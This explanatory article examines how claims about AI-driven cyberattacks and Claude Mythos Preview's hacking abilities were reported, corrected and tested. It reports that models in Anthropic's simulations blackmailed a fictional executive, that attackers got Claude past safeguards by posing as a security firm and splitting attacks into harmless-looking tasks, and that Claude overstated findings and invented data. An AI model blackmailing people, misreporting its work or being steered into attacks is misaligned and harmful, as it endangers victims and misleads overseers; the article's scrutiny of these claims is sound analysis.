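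A month later Anthropic published the broader simulations mentioned earlier, which covered 16 models from several developers. Willison notes in *Agentic Misalignment* that the company stressed the problem wasn't unique to its own models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 blackmailed the fictional executive in 80 per cent of runs. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that the situation was probably a test. This weakens the argument that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, although the runs may have differed in other ways.

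### The first "AI-powered ransomware"

On 26 August 2025 the Slovak security firm ESET reported the first known ransomware powered by AI, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. PromptLock contained prewritten instructions for one of the open models that OpenAI had released three weeks earlier. The model turned these instructions into short scripts that searched a computer's files and then copied or encrypted them.

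ESET had found the samples on VirusTotal, a Google site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. In its press release, ESET (2025) described PromptLock as a proof of concept, a demonstration that something can be done, but called the threat "very real". The story spread quickly. TechRadar promised in the headline of *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* to explain "why we should all be worried". Two days after the announcement, Thailand's national cyber agency passed on the news in ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025). Both articles included the fact that PromptLock was a proof of concept, but only further down.

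The samples came from New York University, where Md Raz, a doctoral student, and his colleagues had built them to show that a language model could run a complete ransomware attack. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the confusion arose when the team uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* reports that ESET learned of the samples' origin within two days. ESET's public correction, an update to its *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025), is dated 3 September, eight days after the announcement.

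In the update, ESET maintained that it had found the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is defensible if "ransomware" covers any program that can lock files for ransom, but most readers would have taken it to mean that criminals had started using one. Some of the corrections were inaccurate too. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* reported that ESET had claimed to find the program "in the wild", meaning in use by attackers, but ESET had called it a proof of concept from the start.

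The prototype was good evidence of a capability, since it showed that a free model could write the necessary scripts. The OECD's incident monitor also listed it, under the title *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), but the entry made clear that it had caused no actual harm.

### Four-fifths of all ransomware attacks

That September, trade sites began to report that AI was behind 80 per cent of ransomware attacks. The figure came from an April working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. Two of the four researchers worked at the cybersecurity centre of MIT's business school, MIT Sloan, and the other two at Safe Security, which sells AI-based security products. They examined about 2,800 attacks and attributed 80.83 per cent of them to "threat actors utilizing AI".

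That phrase describes the attackers rather than the attacks. If a gang carries out 100 attacks and uses a chatbot in only one of them, to translate a ransom note, a count based on whether the attackers use AI would include all 100.

Others soon dropped the distinction. Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware* reports that MIT Sloan cited the paper in a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, went further, writing that AI had "powered" the attacks and that attackers were deploying AI systems able to run whole campaigns on their own. Rosenquist (2025), in *Artificial intelligence used in 80% of ransomware attacks*, repeated the figure but linked to the paper, so readers could check it.

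Security specialists publicly criticized the paper in late October. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher who monitors ransomware groups, objected that it listed nearly every major group as using AI but gave no evidence. The list included Emotet, a malware operation that he said had been defunct for years. Gooding (2025) pointed out in *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware* that none of the US government advisories the paper cited as evidence mentioned AI. Critics also thought the paper read like marketing for Safe Security.

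MIT Sloan then withdrew the paper. TechRadar covered the withdrawal in *Well, that is awkward*, about as prominently as it had covered PromptLock. The school also gave its blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

The PromptLock story took about a week to correct because the program's makers came forward. Nobody could correct the 80 per cent figure that way, so it stood until specialists read the citations, seven weeks after Sivesind's article. The true share of ransomware gangs that use AI is unknown, and the withdrawal doesn't show that it is small.

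### What Anthropic reported in November

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which made a claim that was harder to check and had much greater political effect. The report describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including large technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into "a handful" of them.

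Human operators chose the targets and built software that connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary security tools. The software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences. Claude then examined networks, looked for flaws and sorted stolen data by its value. A person had to approve the move from examining networks to breaking in, and later the final choice of what data to take.

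That August, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude for data theft and extortion but directed the work closely. In the new case, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The company believed this was the first documented large cyberattack that ran mostly without human intervention.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure is less precise than it looks. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests but didn't publish the calculation. The figure covers only "tactical" work, which excludes choosing the targets and building the software. In a shorter version for general readers, Anthropic gave the same figure as a share of the whole campaign and said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

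In one example in the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The human share of the time was therefore between about 1 and 14 per cent. But those minutes included the decision to attack, so time is a poor measure of who was in control.

The general version also stated at first that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. It played down the model's mistakes too. The full report said that Claude "frequently" overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, such as passwords that didn't work, while the general version said that it did both only "occasionally". Anthropic acknowledged in both versions that these errors remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

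### What outsiders could check

Security firms usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like this. These are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations can look for on their own systems. Anthropic published none and didn't name any victims. CyberScoop reported that Beaumont told followers the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products already detected the techniques. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a security consultant rates the report as 90 per cent showing off and 10 per cent value.

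Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms. Those firms could use them to look for the same attackers, and keeping the details private may have stopped the group from learning how Anthropic had caught it. But private sharing did not help journalists or independent researchers verify the story.

*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* raises the possibility that Claude made up some of the information it supposedly stole. Anthropic's count of successful intrusions doesn't depend on Claude's account, because the company's investigators confirmed the intrusions, though they didn't explain how.

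The low success rate was another reason for doubt. If "a handful" means five, then five in six attempts failed. But automation can reduce the effort lost on each failure. An attacker who tries 3 targets and succeeds half the time averages 1.5 break-ins, as does one who tries 30 and succeeds one time in 20. The second attacker is more dangerous overall if the extra attempts take almost no effort, even though each one is less likely to work.

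Critics also complained that the attackers had used familiar methods. Anthropic agreed, but argued that the speed and scale were new. Speed matters because familiar methods can still work if the attack comes before the target fixes the flaw. According to Michael Coates, a security investor who later testified to Congress about the case, organisations took a median of 32 days to fix known flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, while attackers could start exploiting the most serious flaws on a large scale within five days.

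### Murphy, LeCun and a House hearing

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, responded to the report by warning on social media that AI was "going to destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", which means getting rules written to suit the companies they are meant to restrain. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun thought Anthropic and similar companies were using dubious studies to win rules that would shut out open models.

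David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October, before the espionage report came out, and critics made the marketing charge again over Claude Mythos in 2026. Anthropic had an interest in looking vigilant and in promoting AI for defence, which it did at the end of the report. But it also had to admit that attackers had used its product to break into companies and government agencies. LeCun's employer, which had built its AI strategy on open models, had an interest too, and neither side's motives show whether the attack happened as described.

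On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) responded to the report by asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Its letter cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s story once, but 11 of its 12 footnotes refer to Anthropic's report. Committee staff therefore worked mainly from the company's account rather than from the coverage, though the letter doesn't show how members first heard of the case.

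The letter mentioned the model's errors and fabrications, and a press release from the House Committee on Homeland Security called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". Some of the journalism was less careful. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) presented the campaign as the first documented case of an AI-orchestrated cyberattack, without making clear that this was Anthropic's belief.

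Two subcommittees held the hearing on 17 December. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, appeared instead of Amodei. The transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), includes more evidence for the attribution to China than the November report did. Graham cited the network the attackers used to hide, their choice of targets, and working hours that matched a Chinese office schedule, including lunch breaks and national holidays. Another country's hackers could imitate the hours, so the case depends mostly on the technical evidence, which remained private.

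Graham estimated that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. He told members that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" at several points. Josh Brecheen, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired one of the subcommittees, had said in his opening statement that complex attacks could now proceed with "little to no human interaction". He also admitted that many members felt unqualified to discuss the subject.

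Members used the case to support existing proposals. Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, wanted to extend an expiring law on sharing information about cyber threats, and criticised President Trump for allowing sales of advanced chips to China. Other Democrats brought up job cuts at the government's cybersecurity agency. Graham asked first for faster government testing of models, better channels for sharing intelligence, and more AI tools for defenders, and he also supported chip controls. None of his first three requests would have imposed the restrictions on open models that LeCun feared.

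IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* quotes Andy Ogles, the other chairman, as warning that "if we don't get this right, we're screwed". Afterwards he suggested that his subcommittee might form a working group with industry, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*. The report had led Congress to hear a company's evidence within five weeks, but the discussion was mostly about defence and China and barely addressed who should be able to use models like Claude.

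### What ordinary cybercriminals did with AI

Anthropic had also warned that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out large attacks. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked at whether such people were benefiting from AI. The researchers, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, searched a huge archive of cybercrime forums and found 97,895 discussions related to AI that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others.

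When they had a language model pick out relevant discussions, they got mostly long conversations about programming with AI. Random samples showed that other uses were far more common, so relying on the model's selection would have given them a misleading picture of what forum members were doing.

Forum members were fascinated by "dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers promoted as having no safeguards. The press and security companies gave these products plenty of attention. But members mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future, and few described any success. The apparent developers of one well-known product shut it down and complained about the media, writing that the product was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

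Beginners gained little because they couldn't recognise and fix the models' mistakes, and because they could already get ready-made attack scripts. Skilled programmers saved time on routine work. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability. Safeguards also seemed to help, as members complained after late 2024 that jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually stopped working within a week.

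AI was more useful in schemes that already depended on volume, such as junk websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams. One seller offered to make fake nude pictures of any woman for a dollar each. Hughes and colleagues consider this kind of harassment a more urgent problem than AI-assisted hacking, but the stories about PromptLock and Chinese spies did not cover it.

Their results don't contradict Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign. A state-backed group can afford to build and test complicated software, while the forums are open to anyone and attract many beginners. Serious criminals may talk elsewhere or keep a profitable method to themselves. Hughes and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that if a method worked well, somebody would have tried to sell it on the forums, as happened with earlier tools.

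Ben Collier, one of the researchers, also argued at a London conference in 2026 that most of the programming in cybercrime is the same administration and basic engineering that any small start-up needs, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*. Many criminals can therefore use Claude without a jailbreak, and their requests are hard for a developer to spot. A fraudster can get a working website despite safeguards that keep beginners from getting exploits.

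The researchers later extended the study to July 2026. By then many forum members had taken up Claude, but still mainly for ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) is more worrying. It describes individuals and small groups who attacked several victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. These findings could both be true, because company investigators look for the most serious cases, whereas forum researchers see the typical participant. A few offenders may have gained a great deal while most gained little.

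### Stories that progress had stalled

The opposite error was also common in late 2025. GPT-5 met with disappointment when OpenAI released it that August, and within a week the *New Yorker* ran the headline "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" An MIT report that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI projects had failed added to the impression that the technology had peaked. Hughes and colleagues note that critics faulted the report's methods, conclusions and authors' conflicts of interest.

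They also cite an early 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in which 16 experienced developers worked on software they knew well. The developers expected AI tools to speed up their work but took 19 per cent longer with them. The trial was careful, and it is a good reason to be wary of people's impressions of their own productivity. But neither the trial nor the MIT report measured whether models were improving. A company's project can fail because its staff never change how they work, and a trial of one generation of tools can't show a trend.

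In its other work, METR measures a trend by giving models tasks, mostly in software, that human experts have already completed. It then estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which multiplies it by about 3.3 each year. GPT-4's time horizon in 2023 was about five minutes, and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. The advance seemed small to many users because OpenAI had released several better models in between.

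Models fail half of their attempts at tasks as long as their time horizon, and real work is often messier than tasks a program can score. The measure is therefore consistent with the finding that AI slowed some developers down, but it is evidence against the claim that models had stopped improving. So is an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen by about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024, up from about 8 points a year previously.

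Anthropic stated in its November report for general readers that models' cyber capabilities had doubled in six months, according to its evaluations. Graham told the House that models could not do most basic hacking tasks two years earlier and were now beating people in some competitions. Eleven days after publishing the espionage report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, about twice GPT-5's, though the margin of error ran from under two hours to more than twenty.

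## April and May 2026: Claude Mythos Preview in the news and in tests

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it decided not to release publicly because of the model's skill at breaking into software. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use and promised a public report within 90 days.

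Anthropic wrote that the model had uncovered high-severity vulnerabilities by the thousand, and that no major operating system or browser was free of them. It also claimed that AI models could now outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. On the same day, the company published a technical post and a 244-page system card, which contained most of the evidence and qualifications.

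The coverage ranged from alarm to calm. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman called the decision to withhold the model a "terrifying warning sign". Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, quotes him as predicting that if the tool became widely available, every criminal, terrorist organisation and country could hack any major infrastructure system. In Fortune on 13 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that the announcement had caused "an industrywide panic". On 11 April, Michigan Public (2026) mentioned a much more ordinary danger, that people give away their passwords all the time. It also interviewed Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, one of the partners. He said the people who maintain Linux were experimenting with the model but had been overworked even before AI.

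### Thousands of vulnerabilities and 198 reviews

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain where the number came from in their technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They gave the model a program's source code on an isolated machine and asked it, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. They ran many copies at once and assigned each a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain a flaw. Each copy could run the program to check suspected flaws. Another copy then judged whether the reported flaw was real and important, and professional reviewers checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's makers.

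By 7 April the reviewers had checked 198 reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 per cent of cases and were within one level in 98 per cent. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if the other reports held up equally well, the model had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. "Thousands" was therefore a projection from those 198 reports to a much larger number that no person had reviewed. The technical post made this clear, but the announcement stated it as fact.

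A random sample of 198 reports would be large enough to estimate the agreement rate to within about four percentage points. This sample probably wasn't random, because the reviewers received the reports that looked most serious, and the model's ratings may be more or less accurate for the rest. Still, the rate would have to be far lower to change the overall conclusion. If only half of a model's 5,000 high-severity reports deserved that rating, there would still be 2,500 serious flaws.

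Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that Anthropic didn't publish how often the model flagged safe code as vulnerable before any filtering. Researchers who studied similar models found that the models best at spotting real bugs also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in code that had already been fixed. If a tool produces thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them.

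Anthropic had a partial answer. Most of the flaws it described involved errors in how a program uses memory, and an automatic checker can confirm that such an error occurs. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic sent to Mozilla, and all of them were genuine. But the checker doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit an error, and many other kinds of flaw have no equally reliable check.

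Outsiders could verify very little at the time. Over 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let it prove later that it had them in April but don't let anyone check the contents in the meantime.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Finds Thousands of Zero-Day Flaws Across Major Systems* (2026) stated the projection as fact in its headline on 8 April. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) Bloomberg's 24 April editorial, *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), attributed the number to the company but called the model "a world-class hacker" without attribution.

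Tom's Hardware, a technology site, came closest to issuing a correction. Its article *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies 'thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities'* had repeated the claim with few reservations. Within days, another of its writers published *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, which mentioned the 198 reviews. The first article carries no correction, and the site did not retract it, although the Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported that it had.

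The second article also contained new mistakes. It reported that the model could not exploit any of the flaws it found in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. According to Anthropic, the model had combined several of them to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The article also treated a separate benchmark as a check on the "thousands", in which the model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. It caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories and took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took control of none. These results support the claim of a large improvement, but they can't confirm or refute the total because they come from a different search.

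### The Firefox exploit rate

Another widely repeated figure was that Mythos Preview had written working exploits for Firefox 181 times. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts.

In the Firefox test described in the system card, Anthropic gave the model crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla had fixed in version 148. The crashes fell into 50 categories, and the model made five attempts starting from each category, 250 in all. Its target was the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which normally keeps malicious code away from the rest of the computer. An attempt counted as a full success if the model ran its own code and copied a secret file, and as half a success if it gained partial control.

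The 181 full successes make up 72.4 per cent of the 250 attempts. Tom's Hardware's first article wrongly reported that Mythos Preview could exploit 72.4 per cent of the vulnerabilities it found. Opus 4.6 had found these bugs, and almost every successful attempt used the same two, whichever crash Mythos Preview started from.

Anthropic then removed those two bugs and repeated the test. Two sets of online notes on the system card, *Section 3* and *Firefox 147*, give these values from its charts, published on 7 April:

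| Model | Full or partial success, all bugs | Full or partial success, top two removed | Full success, top two removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 85.2% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 7.6% | about 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | 12.0% | 0.8% |

Critics focused on the fall from 72.4 to 4.4 per cent. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a flyingpenguin security blog post from about 13 April, concluded that without the two easy bugs, Mythos Preview was indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6. Ta Nea also reported the fall but, like the blog, left out the partial successes in the second test.

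The blog quoted the percentages correctly, but its conclusion doesn't follow. If the second test also had 250 attempts, Mythos Preview fully succeeded 11 times and Sonnet 4.6 twice. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 2 per cent of the time if the attempts were independent, but that assumption is doubtful because many attempts drew on the same few bugs. The partial successes are much stronger evidence that the models differ, since Mythos Preview gained at least partial control 213 times and Sonnet 4.6 only 30 times.

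The higher rate of full success measures how reliably the model can exploit a promising bug, and the lower rate measures how often it succeeds when only difficult bugs are left. The higher rate is more relevant to attacks, since an attacker would use the best bug available. But neither rate is the chance of breaking into a real copy of Firefox, because the tests ran without the browser's sandbox. Carlini and colleagues did report that the model had combined four flaws in a web browser to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. They couldn't give the details in April, so readers couldn't verify this more impressive result.

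### What the showcase bugs cost

Anthropic's best-known example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for security and often used to run firewalls. When two computers exchange data, the receiver can report which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of each reported range was valid, but not the start. Anyone who could connect to the machine could choose a start so far away that the arithmetic overflowed, making the same number seem both lower than one value and higher than another. OpenBSD would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crash.

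Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, was unimpressed. On 11 April, according to Ta Nea, he pointed out that Anthropic had spent nearly $20,000 to find an OpenBSD bug that couldn't be exploited. He added that few people had a reason to look for bugs in OpenBSD, because it has about 0.1 per cent of the market and pays no rewards for reporting them. He also thinks defenders have the advantage because they can afford far more AI than criminals can.

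The cost is less striking in context. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on about 1,000 runs, which also produced several dozen other findings. If there were three dozen, each would have cost about $550 on average, though most were less serious. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but they acknowledged that nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. "Not exploitable" here means that an attacker could not use the bug to take over machines, though they could use it to crash them repeatedly.

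Hutchins's point about incentives is stronger. A bug's age depends on how hard people have looked for it as well as how hard it is to find. This objection doesn't apply to Anthropic's second example, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, because FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. But Anthropic acknowledges in its technical post that this flaw isn't critical and would be difficult to exploit, and its announcement highlighted the flaw without mentioning either fact.

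His argument about money depends on capable models staying expensive. On 26 June, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap with the frontier. AISI put the lag at four to seven months. Defenders may still have more money, but they can't rely on being the only ones with models that can do this work.

### Could small models do the same?

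The most cited challenge came from AISLE, an AI security start-up. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap open-weight models had reproduced much of Mythos's analysis of the bugs that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models that AISLE tried, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, detected one of these bugs, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Fort concluded that the system around the model, with its built-in security expertise, matters more than the model, and his company sells such a system.

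But AISLE had given the models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint about what to look for, while Mythos Preview had started from whole programs. A reader of Newport's article quoted AISLE's caveat that this help made the results an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a search without it.

For example, suppose that a program has 20,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code), of which 10 contain serious flaws, and that a small model recognises every flaw but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe functions. If the model searched the whole program, it would find the 10 real flaws and raise about 1,000 false alarms. If it were shown only the 10 faulty functions, it would look perfect. AISLE argued that a well-designed system could narrow the search, which is plausible, but this experiment didn't test that.

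Newport credited the head of the AI company Hugging Face with finding that small models could match much of the analysis, then cited Fort's experiment as a further finding. The reader pointed out that both referred to AISLE's work. Sceptics had counted the same work twice, the same mistake reporters make when they treat several articles based on one company's announcement as separate confirmation.

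Newport was right that the basic ability wasn't new. Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 zero-days. A 30 June interview also supports him. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google, says companies that panicked at not getting Mythos could run ordinary models on their code and still find "a ton of vulnerabilities". This is reassuring for companies that want to start looking, but it also suggests that attackers could use ordinary models to find vulnerabilities.

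### The British tests

AISI had access to the model and published its own results in April. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. It was also the first model to complete the 32-step attack on a simulated company network described earlier, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

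AISI had given the model access to the network at the start, and no defenders tried to stop it. The model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access, but that it was not yet known whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before it reached the equipment.

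The press drew opposite conclusions from the same report. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* put the word “unprecedented” in quotation marks, though it doesn't appear in AISI's post. In the technology site Digit, Quinn wrote that it was too early to judge, which matched AISI's view of well-defended systems. But the summary above his article described the model as powerful on isolated tasks and struggling more with complex attack chains, although AISI had found the greatest improvement in those chains.

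In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published on 13 May, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a retest of a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. This version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version was stronger. In December AISI tested newer models against a harder range.

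The May post also gave time horizons for cyber tasks, similar to METR's for software but set at 80 per cent success instead of 50. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that these horizons doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster growth.

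It also couldn't determine how far the models' abilities extended, because they could already complete nearly all of the test's tasks. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, compared with 100 million in the ranges.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

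On 11 June the research organisation Epoch AI published a review of all the public evidence it could find on whether the model's abilities had been exaggerated. Its answer depends on the difference between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it. To find one, a model might read code and identify a place where the program could write to the wrong part of memory. To exploit it, the model must work out the exact input that makes the program do something useful to an attacker, such as run the attacker's commands. An attacker needs to do both, but a defender can often fix a flaw without an exploit.

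Epoch AI found the clearest improvement in exploitation. It combined the results of about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. In April, the model reached a level that the trend predicted for around November, which put it about 7 months ahead (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

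The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. Many of the scores came from companies with products to sell, including Anthropic and OpenAI. But AISI's results showed the same pattern, as did results from two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Even the best models still had room to improve on both benchmarks.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret because no suitable benchmark was hard enough to measure further improvement. Epoch AI instead counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded. The count was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The rise is consistent with the model being better at finding flaws, but it could also reflect heavier use, because Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million in free use.

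The number of flaws found equals the amount spent on searching times the flaws found per dollar. By May the count was about 3.6 times the baseline. If spending had risen by the same factor, that could explain the whole increase without any improvement in the search. Separating the two explanations would require running Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget, and the public counts don't include such a comparison.

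The result from curl, a program that transfers data for many other programs, suggests that older models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. Its maintainers had used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview examined the code in the spring. The model reported one genuine vulnerability, of low severity, and four false alarms. In May, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, concluded in *#Mythos finds a #curl vulnerability* that the "big hype" had been primarily marketing. He saw no evidence that the model found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools.

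The curl result is useful evidence because curl is a difficult test. Its maintainers had already fixed many of the bugs a better tool might otherwise have found, so the result is a poor guide to what the model would find in an ordinary company's neglected software. It also doesn't measure how well the model can exploit bugs, where Epoch AI saw the clearest advance.

Mozilla, by contrast, credited an early version of the model with finding 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150, in a blog post on 21 April. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted that the official security notice credited Claude with only three entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. The two counts don't necessarily conflict, but they show that a headline number depends heavily on what is counted, since one entry can cover a batch of bugs and not every fixed bug gets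 its own.

The quality of the bug reports may matter more than their number, because accurate reports save skilled people time. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), published in May, AI-written bug reports were known until a few months earlier mainly as "unwanted slop" that was quick to produce but slow for volunteers to check. Mozilla was now getting good reports using Mythos Preview and other models. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

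### Why commentators reached opposite conclusions

Two problems with the scores kept the argument going, and Epoch AI's review helps to explain both.

People were discussing two versions of the model under one name. Anthropic had let some testers use an early version, while its partners received a stronger one on 7 April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skills, so anyone who compared the two could fairly conclude that Mythos Preview was not exceptional. The UK's AISI tested the early version before release for its April results, and the stronger version in its May retest. For several weeks, both enthusiasts and sceptics therefore cited AISI scores that understated the abilities of the model Anthropic's partners were using.

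Many familiar benchmarks had also become so easy that they no longer separated the strongest models. Anthropic reported in its system card of 7 April that Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench tasks it was tested on, succeeding on every attempt.

CyberGym is a set of 1,507 known vulnerabilities that a model must trigger from a short description. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent on 7 April, compared with 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6. Newport saw this as solid but incremental progress. The failure rate, however, fell by about half, from 33.4 to 16.9 per cent. Epoch AI estimated that about 5 per cent of the tasks are described too vaguely to solve, so the highest realistic score is about 95 per cent. Both measures are correct, but a difference in percentage points becomes harder to interpret as scores approach the maximum.

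Flyingpenguin rightly pointed out that the test doesn't support the claim about thousands of zero-days either, since the model is told roughly what to look for.

### Was the warning marketing?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* on 8 April. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. He objected that the Firefox test had left out the sandbox, that open-weight models could already do some of the same things, and that the model was only incrementally better than recent ones.

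The first objection was correct for that test. The second was partly correct, although AISLE's experiment made the work much easier. The third was a reasonable reading of general benchmarks in early April, but the later evidence on exploitation counts against it.

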